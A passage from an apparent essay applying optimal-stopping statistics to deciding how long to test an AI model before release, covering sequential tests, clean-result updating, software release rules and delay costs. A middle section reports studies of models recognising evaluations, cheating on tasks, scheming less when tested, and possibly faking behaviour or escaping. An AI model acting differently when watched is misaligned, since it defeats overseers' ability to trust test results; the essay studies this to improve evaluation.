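A developer who wants to avoid curved boundaries might use Wald's sequential probability ratio test. When the two hypotheses are equal and opposite values of μ, the developer stops testing once the total of the results reaches a fixed distance above or below zero. Breakwell and Chernoff compared the optimal rule with the best test of this kind, as did Chernoff in a separate paper.

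In the example, the simpler test does almost as well as the optimal rule. With the best fixed limit, a total of about ±98, the expected cost of testing and mistakes together is $14.0 million, compared with $13.9 million under the optimal rule. Under the fixed limit, testing takes an average of 24 days for a model with no net effect and 5 days for one with a net effect of $20 million a month. The optimal limit narrows over time, but this makes little difference because most campaigns end in the first few weeks, when the optimal limit is also close to 100.

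The gap widens when the developer knows less at the start. If the prior is seven times as wide, the best fixed limit leads to losses about 5% larger than those under the optimal rule. With a prior this wide, μ may be enormous, and the optimal rule lets the developer act on the first clear sign that it is. A fixed limit high enough for close calls makes the developer wait longer than necessary when μ is enormous.

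### When every mistake costs the same

Chernoff's penalty for a wrong decision suits a developer who cares about how much good or harm the model does. A rule or contract may instead set a fixed penalty for being on the wrong side of a line, however narrowly, which statisticians call 0–1 loss. Ekström and Vaicenavicius recount that the statistician John Bather studied this case with a normal prior in 1962. They extended the analysis to general priors, and their method also works when the two mistakes carry different penalties, such as when wrongly releasing a model is worse than wrongly withholding it.

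With a fixed penalty L, a developer who cannot tell the sign of μ has an expected loss of about L/2, even if μ is tiny. The balance that gave the two-thirds law now makes the testing time for close calls proportional to L/c. Multiplying c by eight cuts that time to an eighth, instead of a quarter as under the two-thirds law, and multiplying L by eight makes it eight times as long. A fixed penalty can therefore lead developers to spend a long time testing models whose release would do little good or harm.

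The stopping boundary still narrows. With a normal prior, Ekström and Vaicenavicius proved that the probability at which the developer should stop moves steadily towards 50%. Mistakes do not become less serious over time in this version, so the narrowing must come from the other cause, which is that a small μ makes further evidence too weak to justify gathering it.

They also found that the boundaries eventually stop narrowing if the developer is certain that μ is not close to zero, for example that it is either above 2 or below −2. If the sign of μ is still unclear after a long time, almost all of the remaining probability lies close to those two values. The problem then becomes the two-state problem, and the boundaries settle at its fixed thresholds. The choice between the two mathematical models thus depends on whether the developer believes that a release could have almost no net effect.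 If so, the required confidence should keep falling as testing goes on. If every unsafe model would do substantial harm, the required confidence should not fall below a certain level.

### Testing a model with a limited life

In Chernoff's problem, k does not depend on how long testing takes. But if the developer expects to replace the model in 25 months, five months of testing leaves only 20 months in which the decision matters.

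The statistician Francis Anscombe proposed a model of this kind for clinical trials in 1963. Doctors have two treatments and N patients in all. They treat n pairs of patients, giving one treatment to each member of a pair, and then give whichever treatment did better to the remaining N − 2n. If the treatments differ by |μ| per patient, the trial causes a loss of n|μ|, because half of the patients in it get the worse treatment. Choosing the worse treatment at the end adds a loss of (N − 2n)|μ|. The model includes no separate loss for making observations. A longer trial gives better evidence but leaves fewer patients to benefit from it.

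Chernoff and Petkau (1979), in *Sequential Medical Trials Involving Paired Data*, solved a continuous version with the same free-boundary method. Their rule gives the chance of a wrong choice that doctors should accept at each stage. It depends on t, the share of all obtainable information that the doctors already have, including the prior. When t is small, the acceptable chance is about equal to t, so with 1% of the information they should stop only if the chance of a wrong choice is about 1% or less. The acceptable chance rises to about 40% when t is 90%, and reaches 50% at the end, when a mistake would affect few people because hardly any patients remain.

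Anscombe had suggested a simpler rule, which is to stop when the chance of a wrong choice is at most t/2. Doctors following it test somewhat too long at the beginning and stop somewhat too soon near the end. Even so, Chernoff and Petkau found that the expected loss under the optimal rule is 94% to 100% of the expected loss under Anscombe's in the cases they tabulated. Another proposal, to stop as soon as no further trial of fixed length would be worthwhile, performed much worse. It ends the trial too early because it ignores the value of being able to stop partway through.

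The advantage over a fixed sample grows with the population. When the prior has a mean of zero, the best fixed number of pairs is

n = N / [√(9 + 4Nσ₀²/σ²) + 3]

If σ₀ equals σ, this gives 49 pairs for 10,000 patients and about 500 for a million. The expected loss grows in proportion to √N, so it is about ten times as large for a million patients. Under the optimal stopping rule, the loss grows only as (log N)², so it roughly doubles.

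An earlier table by Chernoff has a similar pattern, for a game of fixed length in which the player can stop at any time. The player should stop at a significance level of 2% when 1% of the game has passed, 29% at the halfway point and 50% at the end.

Half of the patients in the trial already receive the better treatment, whereas in most AI testing, ordinary users do not have the model until it is released. *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited* (Jobjörnsson and Christensen, 2017) studies a closer parallel, in which patients outside the trial continue to receive the standard treatment, and the stopping boundaries are no longer symmetric. If an AI model is better than what people already use, they lose some of its benefit every day that testing continues, but if it is worse, the only cost of waiting is that of the tests.

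The developer may not know how long the model's commercial life will be, because a better one could replace it at any time. Jobjörnsson and Christensen also allowed for a random number of patients, and found explicit solutions in some special cases. If the chance of replacement is the same every month, the expected remaining life stays the same however long testing has taken. The developer then has no reason to lower the required confidence just because time has passed, although they should still lower it if the evidence suggests that μ is small.

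## Clean test results and rare failures

In Wald's and Chernoff's models, every test result is noisy and can favor either conclusion. Tests for severe failures often work differently. Testers may spend weeks trying to get a model to help with a biological weapon or to sabotage its operator's work. If they succeed, the question is nearly settled. If they find nothing, the developer has to decide how many days of clean results are enough.

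### How clean results lower p

Suppose that a safe model never fails these tests. A single failure then raises p to 100%, and the developer withholds the model. An unsafe model fails at a constant detection rate λ, which is the chance per day that testing exposes a failure. The chance that an unsafe model gets through t days without failing is e^(−λt), while a safe model always gets through. Bayes' rule in its odds form therefore gives, after t clean days,

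p/(1 − p) = prior odds × e^(−λt)

For example, with a prior of 5% and a λ of 0.1 per day, 50 of every 1,000 models are unsafe. After ten days of testing, about 18 of those 50 have still shown no failures, as have all 950 safe models, so p is 18/968, or 1.9%. Every further ten clean days divides the odds that a model is unsafe by about 2.7. The daily fall in p is roughly λp(1 − p), so it shrinks as p gets small, and p never reaches zero.

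Peskir and Shiryaev solved a more general problem in *Sequential Testing Problems for Poisson Processes*. Events arrive at random at one of two possible rates, and the tester has to work out which. Wald's sequential probability ratio test is optimal for this problem too. Setting the lower rate to zero gives the case described here.

### The rule and a 30-day example

One more day of testing exposes a failure with probability λp, and doing so avoids H, the harm expected from releasing an unsafe model. The day costs m, the money spent on testing. It also costs b, the benefit lost per day of delay, but only if the model is safe, which has probability 1 − p. The developer should therefore continue while

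λpH > m + b(1 − p)

With each clean day, p falls, so the left side of the inequality shrinks and the right side grows. Once the inequality fails, further clean results cannot make it hold again. The one-step look-ahead rule could end testing too early in Wald's problem, but here it gives the exact point to stop testing and release.

If m is small enough to ignore, testing ends when the odds have fallen to b/(λH). The time this takes is

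T = (1/λ) ln[prior odds × λH/b]

Suppose H is $20 billion and b is $5 million per day, with the prior and λ as before. These figures are illustrative, and a later section covers how to estimate b. The prior odds are 1/19 and λH/b is 400, so T is 10 × ln(21), or about 30 days.

| Clean days so far | p | Expected harm avoided by another day ($ millions) | Expected benefit lost ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
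| 0 | 5% | 100 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 1.9% | 38 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 0.7% | 14 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 0.26% | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 0.10% | 1.9 | 5.0 |

The developer knows the length of this campaign in advance, because only a failure can change the plan. By the end, testing would have caught about 95% of unsafe models. If the tests cost $1 million a day, the campaign would be about two days shorter.

If b doubles to $10 million, testing ends (ln 2)/λ sooner, or about 7 days. This reduction does not depend on H. If H is $200 billion, testing lasts 53 days instead of 30, and doubling b still shortens it by 7 days. A higher cost subtracts a fixed number of days here, whereas in Chernoff's problem it divides the time spent on a close decision.

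The subtraction applies only while there is testing left to remove. If b is above about $105 million, another day of testing costs more than it saves even at the prior of 5%, so the developer should decide at once. Doubling b from $80 million to $160 million therefore removes only the three days of testing that were worthwhile at $80 million.

### Whether to release at the end

The rule compares another day of testing with release, so the developer still has to check that release is better than withholding. Let B be the benefit that a safe model would bring from the day testing ends. Release pays if (1 − p)B is greater than pH. When testing stops, pH equals b(1 − p)/λ, so the condition simplifies to

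B > b/λ

In the example, p is 0.25% when testing stops, and the expected harm from release is $50 million. Release is therefore worthwhile if B is more than $50 million, which is ten days of benefit.

Suppose the developer expects to replace the model 120 days from now, so releasing a safe model today would be worth $600 million. Without tests, the developer would withhold the model, because the expected benefit of $570 million is less than the expected harm of $1 billion. After 30 clean days, about $450 million of benefit remains and the developer should release the model. The plan is worth about $378 million on average. If the developer expected to replace the model within 40 days, the plan would be worth nothing, because too little benefit would remain when testing ended.

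### Failures that the tests cannot expose

So far, the tests could expose every severe failure if they ran for long enough. In practice, some failures may depend on a situation that the testers never create. Let q be the probability that the model has a failure the tests can expose, and r the probability that it is unsafe in a way they cannot, so that p = q + r. Another day of testing can only catch the exposable failures, so the rule becomes

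λqH > m + b(1 − p)

As clean results accumulate, q approaches zero, but they don't rule out hidden failures, so p can't fall below r/(1 − q), where r and q are the prior values. If the 5% prior consists of 4 points for failures that testing can expose and 1 point for hidden ones, the floor is 1/96, or about 1%.

How long to test depends on the part of p that testing can expose, but whether to release depends on all of p. The table below keeps the other numbers from the example, including the replacement after 120 days.

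| How the 5% prior divides | Days of testing under the rule | p afterwards | Benefit needed to justify release ($ millions) | Benefit remaining ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All exposable | 30 | 0.25% | 50 | 448 |
| 4 points exposable, 1 hidden | 28 | 1.3% | 261 | 459 |
| 1 point exposable, 4 hidden | 14 | 4.3% | 892 | 528 |

With 1 point hidden, the campaign is only two days shorter, but the final p is about five times as high. A developer who believed the tests could expose everything would be far too confident, although releasing the model would still be the right decision.

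With 4 points hidden, the developer should not release even after a clean campaign, so there is no reason to run it. Longer testing would not help, even if it were free and instantaneous, because p would not fall below 4% and the expected harm of about $800 million would exceed the benefit of the model. The developer must find a different test or withhold the model. A second method that exposed the hidden failures at a rate of 0.1 per day would be worth using. It would take about 28 more days, after which release would require $100 million of remaining benefit, and about $387 million would be left.

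### Models that recognise a test

A failure can also stay hidden because the model recognises the test and behaves better than it would in ordinary use. If an unsafe model recognises 80% of test runs and behaves well in those, the detection rate falls from 0.1 to 0.02, and after 30 clean days p is 2.8% instead of 0.26%. If the model recognises every run, clean results do not lower p.

Repeating the same tests does not reveal whether a model behaves differently in use. *The Evaluation Differential* proves that a score averaged over test-like and ordinary conditions cannot show how much behaviour differs between them. A model that misbehaves in every test and never in use can get the same average as one that misbehaves half the time in both. In the paper's worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, within the 10% safety limit. If recognising tests suppresses scheming by 20 percentage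 points, the rate in use is 25%.

Current models are good at recognising tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. Each model's score was how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best. These scores may overstate how often models notice tests without being asked. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

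Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent testing group, found that covert misbehaviour became more common when they suppressed models' reasoning about their situation, and less common when they added reasoning about being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its awareness of tests, which in some cases made the model more likely to take misaligned actions. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that telling models they were being evaluated greatly reduced the influence of their own values on their answers.

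By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which open-weight models' stated awareness of a test had little effect on their behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), frontier models controlled simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% when it did not, but awareness did not seem to affect outcomes systematically. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct behaviour in a test but carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

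The effect may depend on how a model interprets the test's objective. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in tests and in real use, and found that all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's objective substantially improved its performance, and giving it a false objective worsened its performance. If safe models fail tests because they misinterpret them, a failure is no longer conclusive, and the developer again faces Wald's problem, in which both passes and failures can be misleading.

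Results for one model may not hold for the next. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a coding task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it, while Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% without it and 7% with it. The author describes the work as tentative, and it covers only one task, but a developer who had measured λ on the older model could badly overestimate it for the newer one.

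Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably correct for this. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 appear in the model's system card, the safety report Anthropic published with it in February 2026. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Yet when the institute showed each model one test conversation and one real one, Opus 4.6 identified the test 80% of the time and Opus 4.5 did so 72% of the time. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models can also behave more safely because of what they learned about tests during training, without mentioning it.

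Anthropic also looks inside its models for awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic did not report how much behaviour changed or in which direction. A developer would need both to adjust λ.

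Apollo ran into this limit when it tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. It found no egregious misalignment, but the model often mentioned being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would take significant time, and decided not to give a formal assessment. Its summary for the system card said that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment, which means that the clean results did not change p.

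### Software with many faults

Researchers have studied a similar decision for ordinary software since the 1970s. A large program may contain hundreds of faults, most of them minor, and its developer must decide how many to find before release. In 1988 the statisticians S. R. Dalal and C. L. Mallows solved a Bayesian version of this problem. A later note with the same title as their paper, *When Should One Stop Testing Software?*, explains their rule and applies it to simulated data.

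The program has an unknown number of faults, N, of which testers have found K by day t. Each fault takes a random time to find, with the same detection rate λ. Testing costs f per day, including the cost of delay. Dalal and Mallows (1992), in *When to Stop Testing Software?*, explicitly allow for business opportunities lost while testing continues. Fixing a fault costs a after release and c less before release. The total loss from stopping on day t is then

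L = ft − cK + aN

The developer cannot change N by testing, so the decision depends on the first two terms. By day t, testers have found on average a share 1 − e^(−λt) of the faults. If they have found K, about K/(e^(λt) − 1) remain. The next day of testing should find a fraction λ of those and save c on each, so testing is worthwhile while cλK/(e^(λt) − 1) is greater than f. Rearranging gives the rule of Dalal and Mallows, which is to stop as soon as

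(f/c) × (e^(λt) − 1)/λ ≥ K

This is the same balance as in the clean-testing rule, with p replaced by the expected number of remaining faults and H by the saving c. When testing stops, about f/(cλ) faults remain on average.

In the simulation, the program had 1,250 faults and the true detection rate λ was 0.02 per day, estimated from the data as 0.019. A day of testing cost five times what finding a fault early saved (f/c = 5). The rule ended testing on day 82, when testers had found 989 faults and the estimate of the number remaining was 261, which was correct. Another day would have found about five more faults, just enough to cover the day's cost. Doubling f, the cost of a day, would bring release forward by (ln 2)/λ, or about 35 days.

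The rule is reliable when there are many faults and the developer is unsure how many to expect. If the developer knows the average number of faults for programs of this kind, and the actual number follows a Poisson distribution with that average, the best plan is to test for a fixed time, because the number of faults already found doesn't help predict the number left.

The rule also assumes that repairs are the only changes to the program. *When to stop testing for large software systems with changing code* (Dalal and McIntosh, 1994) extends the approach to programs that developers are still changing during testing.

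Other models allow a program's reliability to change after each repair. Ruggeri and Soyer review these models in *Game and Decision Models for Software Testing* (2017). In *Optimal stopping in software testing* (2003), Morali and Soyer study a developer who tests until a failure occurs or a set time passes, modifies the program, and then chooses whether to release it or test for another stage. Backward induction gives the best choice, as in the two-test example, but the full calculation is difficult, so Morali and Soyer found conditions under which the developer needs to look only one stage ahead.

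*A Sequential Software Release Policy* (Chang, 2004) uses another shortcut. After each repair, the developer calculates how long the program must run without a failure before release. If it fails sooner, the developer repairs it and recalculates. On one set of real failure data, the rule led to release after the sixth failure. Cutting the cost of testing to a tenth delayed release until after the 52nd failure, because the required failure-free period became longer and the program kept failing before the period ended. Cutting the cost of failures after release to a tenth instead led to release after the fourth failure.

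### Testing again after a failure

For safety-critical software, regulators usually insist that developers fix every known fault, however small. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied how much testing a program needs after such a repair. Their example was the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The operator wanted to show with 99% confidence that the software would fail in fewer than one in 1,000 emergencies.

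With a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, the software must handle 4,602 simulated emergencies without a failure. If it fails, the developer repairs it and tests it again. A simple policy is to treat the repaired software as new and require another 4,602 clean results. This policy ignores the failure as well as the earlier successes, so it may be less cautious than it seems.

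Littlewood and Wright instead keep both kinds of evidence. If the software fails once, they require 6,635 tests in total. A failure on test 1,000 means it needs 5,635 clean results after the repair, which is more than the simple policy requires. If it fails on test 4,602, it needs only 2,033.

They preferred a stricter rule, based on the chance that the software will handle a given number of future emergencies without failing. After 4,602 clean tests, testers can be 99% sure that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, but the chance of getting through the next 1,000 emergencies without a failure is only 82%. If the target is instead a 99% chance of getting through the next 46, the first test is still 4,602 emergencies long. Under this rule, a failure always makes the next test longer. Even if the failure comes on the last of the 4,602 emergencies, the software then needs at least 4,627 more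 clean results.

These rules contain no delay cost, so doubling b would not reduce the number of tests they require. The regulator sets the required confidence directly, whereas in the clean-testing formula it follows from H, b and λ. A later section covers similar statistical certificates for AI failures that nobody has yet seen.

Littlewood and Wright do not count repairs as reducing the risk, because a repair may remove only a tiny part of it. They also leave out the possibility that a repair introduces a worse fault, and they acknowledge that this makes even their stricter rule not conservative enough. An AI developer who retrains a model after a failed test faces both problems.

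The calculations also require test cases that are statistically representative of real use. The reactor's operator had a simulator that could produce such cases. An AI developer would need tests that the model could not tell apart from ordinary use, and the results of Li and colleagues suggest that models can recognize many current tests.

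## What a day of delay costs

The 30-day test campaign in the last section depended on a delay cost, b, of $5 million a day. A figure like that combines different kinds of losses. Delay may eliminate a benefit or only postpone it, the benefit may depend on the model being safe, and a loss to the developer may be a gain to someone else.

### Lost benefits and late benefits

While a model is in testing, the developer earns nothing from it, and many users go without something they would have valued at more than its price. How much of this loss is permanent depends on whether testing shortens the model's useful life. The $5 million figure was based on a fixed replacement date, so each day of testing meant one less day of use. If the model's useful life starts at release instead, as it might for a model built for one customer's 120-day project, the whole $600 million of benefit still arrives,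 but later.

Economists usually handle late benefits with a discount rate, ρ, which is the fraction of value lost for each day of waiting. Discounting applies to everything that release would bring, including harm, so the developer should test for another day while

λpH > m + ρ[(1 − p)B − pH]

where B is the benefit of a safe model and the bracket is the expected net value of release. At 10% a year, putting off $600 million by a day costs about $160,000, which is a thirtieth of $5 million. With the other numbers unchanged, the developer should test for 65 days instead of 30.

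The difference is greatest when release is barely worthwhile. The bracket is then close to zero, so under discounting the developer loses almost nothing by waiting except the money spent on tests. With a fixed replacement date, each day of delay still loses a full day of benefit if the model is safe.

A developer who already counts a full day's lost revenue for each day of delay should not add a further cost for the model's ageing, because that would count the same loss twice. Ageing can even lengthen testing. If newer models make this one 1% less valuable each day, each day of delay costs slightly less than the one before, and the 30-day testing campaign grows to 34 days. But less benefit remains from release when testing ends, so the developer is more likely to find that releasing the model is no longer worthwhile.

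### Losses that depend on whether the model is safe

In the clean-testing formula, b applies only if the model is safe. Staff pay and reserved computing cost the same either way, so they belong in m. When p is well below 1%, as at the end of a clean campaign, it hardly matters whether a loss is counted in b or m.

This distinction matters much more when the developer suspects that the model is unsafe. In an earlier example, each noisy test cost $2 million to run and $8 million in delay. Charging the full $10 million in both states gave a continuation region from 7% to 55%. If the $8 million is lost only when the model is safe, the region runs from about 6% to 74%. A developer at p = 60% should then run another test, because its expected cost is only $5.2 million. Under the flat charge, the same developer would have withheld the model.

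### The developer's loss and society's loss

When a customer tires of waiting and buys from a rival, the developer loses the profit and the rival gains most of it. For society this is largely a transfer, and the loss is whatever the customer gives up by using a second-best product. When delay withholds health or productivity benefits that no other product would provide, society loses those benefits, but the developer loses only the part it could have charged for.

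The table shows two invented models. In both cases, the developer and the regulator see the same clean results and disagree only about b. The other numbers come from the 30-day example.

| Daily loss if the model is safe ($ millions) | Coding model: developer | Coding model: regulator | Medical model: developer | Medical model: regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit that goes to rivals | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
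| Profit that nobody else would earn | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Benefit to users beyond the price | 0 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Total (b) | 5 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Clean days before release | 30 | 40 | 30 | 17 |

Because the coding model has close substitutes, the regulator would test it ten days longer than the developer would. The regulator would release the medical model, which has no close substitutes, about two weeks before the developer would. A regulator who counts only social losses can therefore be less cautious than the developer. The comparison leaves out the chance that a rival releases first, and it assumes that liability rules make the developer pay for all of H.

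### Three attempts to put a number on waiting

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) reports a study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the US policy institute. They compared 500 scenarios for introducing self-driving cars, and waiting for nearly perfect cars did not save more lives in the long run in any of them. In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulation keeps the cars off the market until they are nearly perfect, in 2040, and they save 580,000. The 20-year wait means 520,000 fewer lives saved, or about 71 for each day of delay.

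That figure depends on assumptions about how quickly people buy the cars and how quickly the cars improve. RAND says that its model does not predict either of these, but works out the deaths that follow from a user's hypotheses. The early cars are also safer than human drivers by assumption. In the terms used here, the 71 lives a day are an estimate of b with p set to zero, and they give no guidance on how long to test a car that might be worse than a human driver. Kalra and Groves acknowledged that there was no accepted way to measure this. Kalra also thought that the right time for release was probably somewhere between the two extremes, because a public backlash after an early crash could stop the whole industry. (Kalra's spouse had co-founded a self-driving vehicle company. RAND states that this did not influence the research.)

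*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models a much larger trade-off, in which an AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction. Society should keep using the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the risk. In the United States that value is now about 6, and it rises as people get richer. If the yearly risk is 1%, the ratio is 10 and some use of the AI is worthwhile, but at 2% the ratio is 5, which is below 6, so society should not use it at all.

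In Jones's model, how long to use an AI that carries a 1% annual risk of extinction depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, the best choice is 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If extra consumption loses its value faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), it is four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. The loss from going without AI therefore depends heavily on this coefficient, and it also depends on health gains. In a second version of the model, where the extinction risk comes all at once, the higher coefficient makes a risk of up to 4.9% acceptable, but the limit rises to 29% if AI also halves the death rate.

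Jones did not model delay as a way to reduce the risk, but noted that it might be worthwhile. A published extension added a pause during which safety research lowers the yearly risk. A six-month pause that cut the risk from 1% to 0.9% or 0.95% raised the value of the future by up to 3.3% in some cases and reduced it by around 0.4% in others. In the extension's calculations, the best length for a pause was often zero. In August 2025 its author reported a coding error in those calculations. The program had returned answers that were better than nearby ones but not necessarily the best overall. With the code corrected, pausing was worthwhile in some further cases.

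In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) measures the harm of waiting in deaths, considering only people who are alive today. By his figures, they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligent AI, and 1,400 years if it arrives safely and cures ageing. Launching it at once would then increase their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. If it would add only 20 years of life, that threshold would be 33%.

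Waiting allows safety work to reduce the danger, while people go on dying of other causes. If P is the initial chance of catastrophe, a is the rate at which safety work lowers it, and h₀ and h₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best time to wait is

T = (1/a) ln[P(h₀ + a)/(h₀ − h₁)]

This resembles the clean-testing formula, except that waiting makes the AI safer instead of only revealing how safe it already is. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait is zero for an initial risk of 5%, eight months for 20%, and 9.4 years for 50%.

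Discounting can lengthen or shorten the best wait. At 3% a year, it rises from eight months to 2.6 years, because centuries of extra life count for less while the risk of dying soon counts almost in full. But if life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best wait is zero again, because waiting also postpones that better life and a high discount rate gives this loss more weight.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also includes a version with safety tests, which an AI fails with a probability equal to its true risk. The tests increased expected welfare in all eight scenarios Bostrom compared, but they did not always delay the launch. In one scenario they lengthened the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years, and in another they shortened it from 6.3 to 4.2 years.

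The weak point is that the formula converts a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. Bostrom puts actual deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 0.75% of the world's population a year. This rate is lower because most deaths come late in life. With 0.75% in the formula, the eight-month wait becomes 11 years. That is somewhat too long, since the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, but the 2.5% rate clearly overstates how many of them would die in the first years of waiting.

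Who counts is also disputed, and leaving out future generations makes H much smaller. Bostrom leaves them for later work and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

### When the developer is already using the model

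The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delay may also create dangers if the developer goes on using the model internally. It appeared when Anthropic had been using Claude Mythos internally for four months without releasing it to the public. The main worry is a model that can do AI research by itself. If such a model has bad goals, it may pass them on to the successor it helps build. Testing the successor before release could then come too late, because the successor might fake good behaviour, influence the release decision or escape. Meanwhile, the public and most of the government would not know what the company's AI could do, and a few insiders would have a growing advantage over everyone else.

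To put this in the stopping rule, let g be the extra harm expected from each day of non-public use if the model is unsafe. Only the extra harm counts, because internal use would continue after release. The developer should test for another day while

λpH > m + b(1 − p) + gp

In the 30-day example, a g of $500 million a day shortens testing by only three days. To justify skipping the tests altogether, g would have to be about $1.9 billion a day, which means less than eleven days of non-public use would do as much harm as releasing the unsafe model. That could be true of an AI close to automating research, but it is hard to believe of an ordinary product. Testing can also reduce the danger from non-public use, since a developer who finds a serious failure may stop using the model internally.

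One reader replied that the argument supports delaying development and internal use as well, and the essay's subtitle makes the same exception. Suspending internal use during testing reduces g to zero, but it adds to b because the developer's staff have to work without the model.

The essay also concedes that public release gives criminals access to the model and lets rival developers use it for their own research or train on its outputs. The author thinks this help to AI research is plausibly the biggest drawback, but tentatively judges that the benefits of release outweigh it. The author expects delay to help with misuse in the near term but probably to do harm in the long term, and accepts that delaying public release might be a useful first step towards slowing development.

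Outsiders have little basis for estimating g. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal use appeared to be absent, even though companies will use their most advanced systems internally first. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that most legal duties begin only when a developer releases a system externally. California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the law does not specify what information about that use they should disclose, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). A regulator can therefore delay a release without knowing how much the company uses the model in the meantime.

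### Inflated delay costs

A developer who wants to release a model can always find more losses to include in b, and outsiders will struggle to check them. In the 30-day example, the developer would at first have to claim a b above $105 million, 21 times the true figure, to justify skipping the tests. But as clean results come in, the developer needs to exaggerate less. A claim of $39 million is enough to justify stopping on day 10, $14 million on day 20, and less than $9 million on day 25.

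The next table shows what happens when the developer gets one of the other inputs wrong by a factor of ten. The extra loss is the increase in expected harm and lost benefit compared with stopping on the right day.

| Error | Days of testing | Extra expected loss ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 |
| b too high, or H or the prior odds too low | 7 | 320 |
| b too low, or H or the prior odds too high | 53 | 70 |
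| λ too high | 5 | 420 |
| λ too low | 74 | 160 |

Stopping too early is much worse than stopping too late. Each unnecessary day of testing costs at most $5 million, while each day of testing near the start avoids up to $100 million of expected harm. Errors in λ matter most because λ determines both how much another day of testing would catch and how much evidence the clean days so far provide.

Overestimating λ can also lead the developer to release a model they should withhold. If λ is really 0.02, the expected harm from release after 30 clean days is about $560 million, not $50 million. That exceeds the expected benefit, which is about $440 million with a replacement due on day 120.

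Honest errors are likely to be smallest for b, because a developer can compare it with sales of earlier models. H and the prior concern a disaster that has not happened, and λ depends on failures that nobody has found. But a developer who wants to stop early could just as easily understate H as overstate b, so checking b alone is not enough.

Writing down all four numbers before testing starts makes this harder, because together they determine how long testing lasts if every result is clean. Clean results are a reason to lower p, but not to raise b. If b rises on day 25, the developer has to point to something else that changed, such as a rival's release. The developer can list in advance which events would count. This commitment would also counter a tendency that Reshidi and colleagues found in the laboratory, where people settled for less certainty as time passed.

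Choosing b beforehand may also help with the opposite problem, a developer who keeps postponing a launch. Bostrom compares this developer to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but hesitates at the edge. Each time the date arrives, the immediate risk seems larger than the distant benefit, and the developer postpones again. With b already set, the developer would see how much would be lost with each further postponement.

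## Faster testing, late results and deadlines

In the earlier examples, the pace of testing is fixed, so developers can save time only by running fewer tests. In practice, they can also pay to finish sooner by running several tests at once, hiring more testers or renting more computers.

### Tests in sequence and in batches

Suppose a developer will release a model only after ten clean results and withhold it at the first failure. Each test takes three days and costs $2 million. A safe model never fails, an unsafe one fails each test with probability 50%, and p is 40% at the start. The developer can run the tests one after another, in two batches of five, or all at once. The final decision is the same in every case, because the model has to pass the same ten tests.

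If the model is safe, testing takes 30 days in sequence, six days in two batches and three days in a single batch. If it is unsafe, testing in sequence ends after an average of two tests. With batches of five, the average is 5.2, because the developer pays for five tests before seeing any result. The table shows the expected costs in millions of dollars and includes the delay cost only if the model is safe.

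| Plan | Spending on tests | Total if delay costs $50,000 a day | Total if delay costs $1 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten in sequence | 13.6 | 14.5 | 31.6 |
| Two batches of five | 16.1 | 16.3 | 19.7 |
| One batch of ten | 20.0 | 20.1 | 21.8 |

Testing in sequence is cheapest at the low delay cost, and testing in two batches is cheapest at the high one. The two plans cost the same when delay costs about $175,000 a day. Above about $2.2 million a day, the developer should run all ten tests at once.

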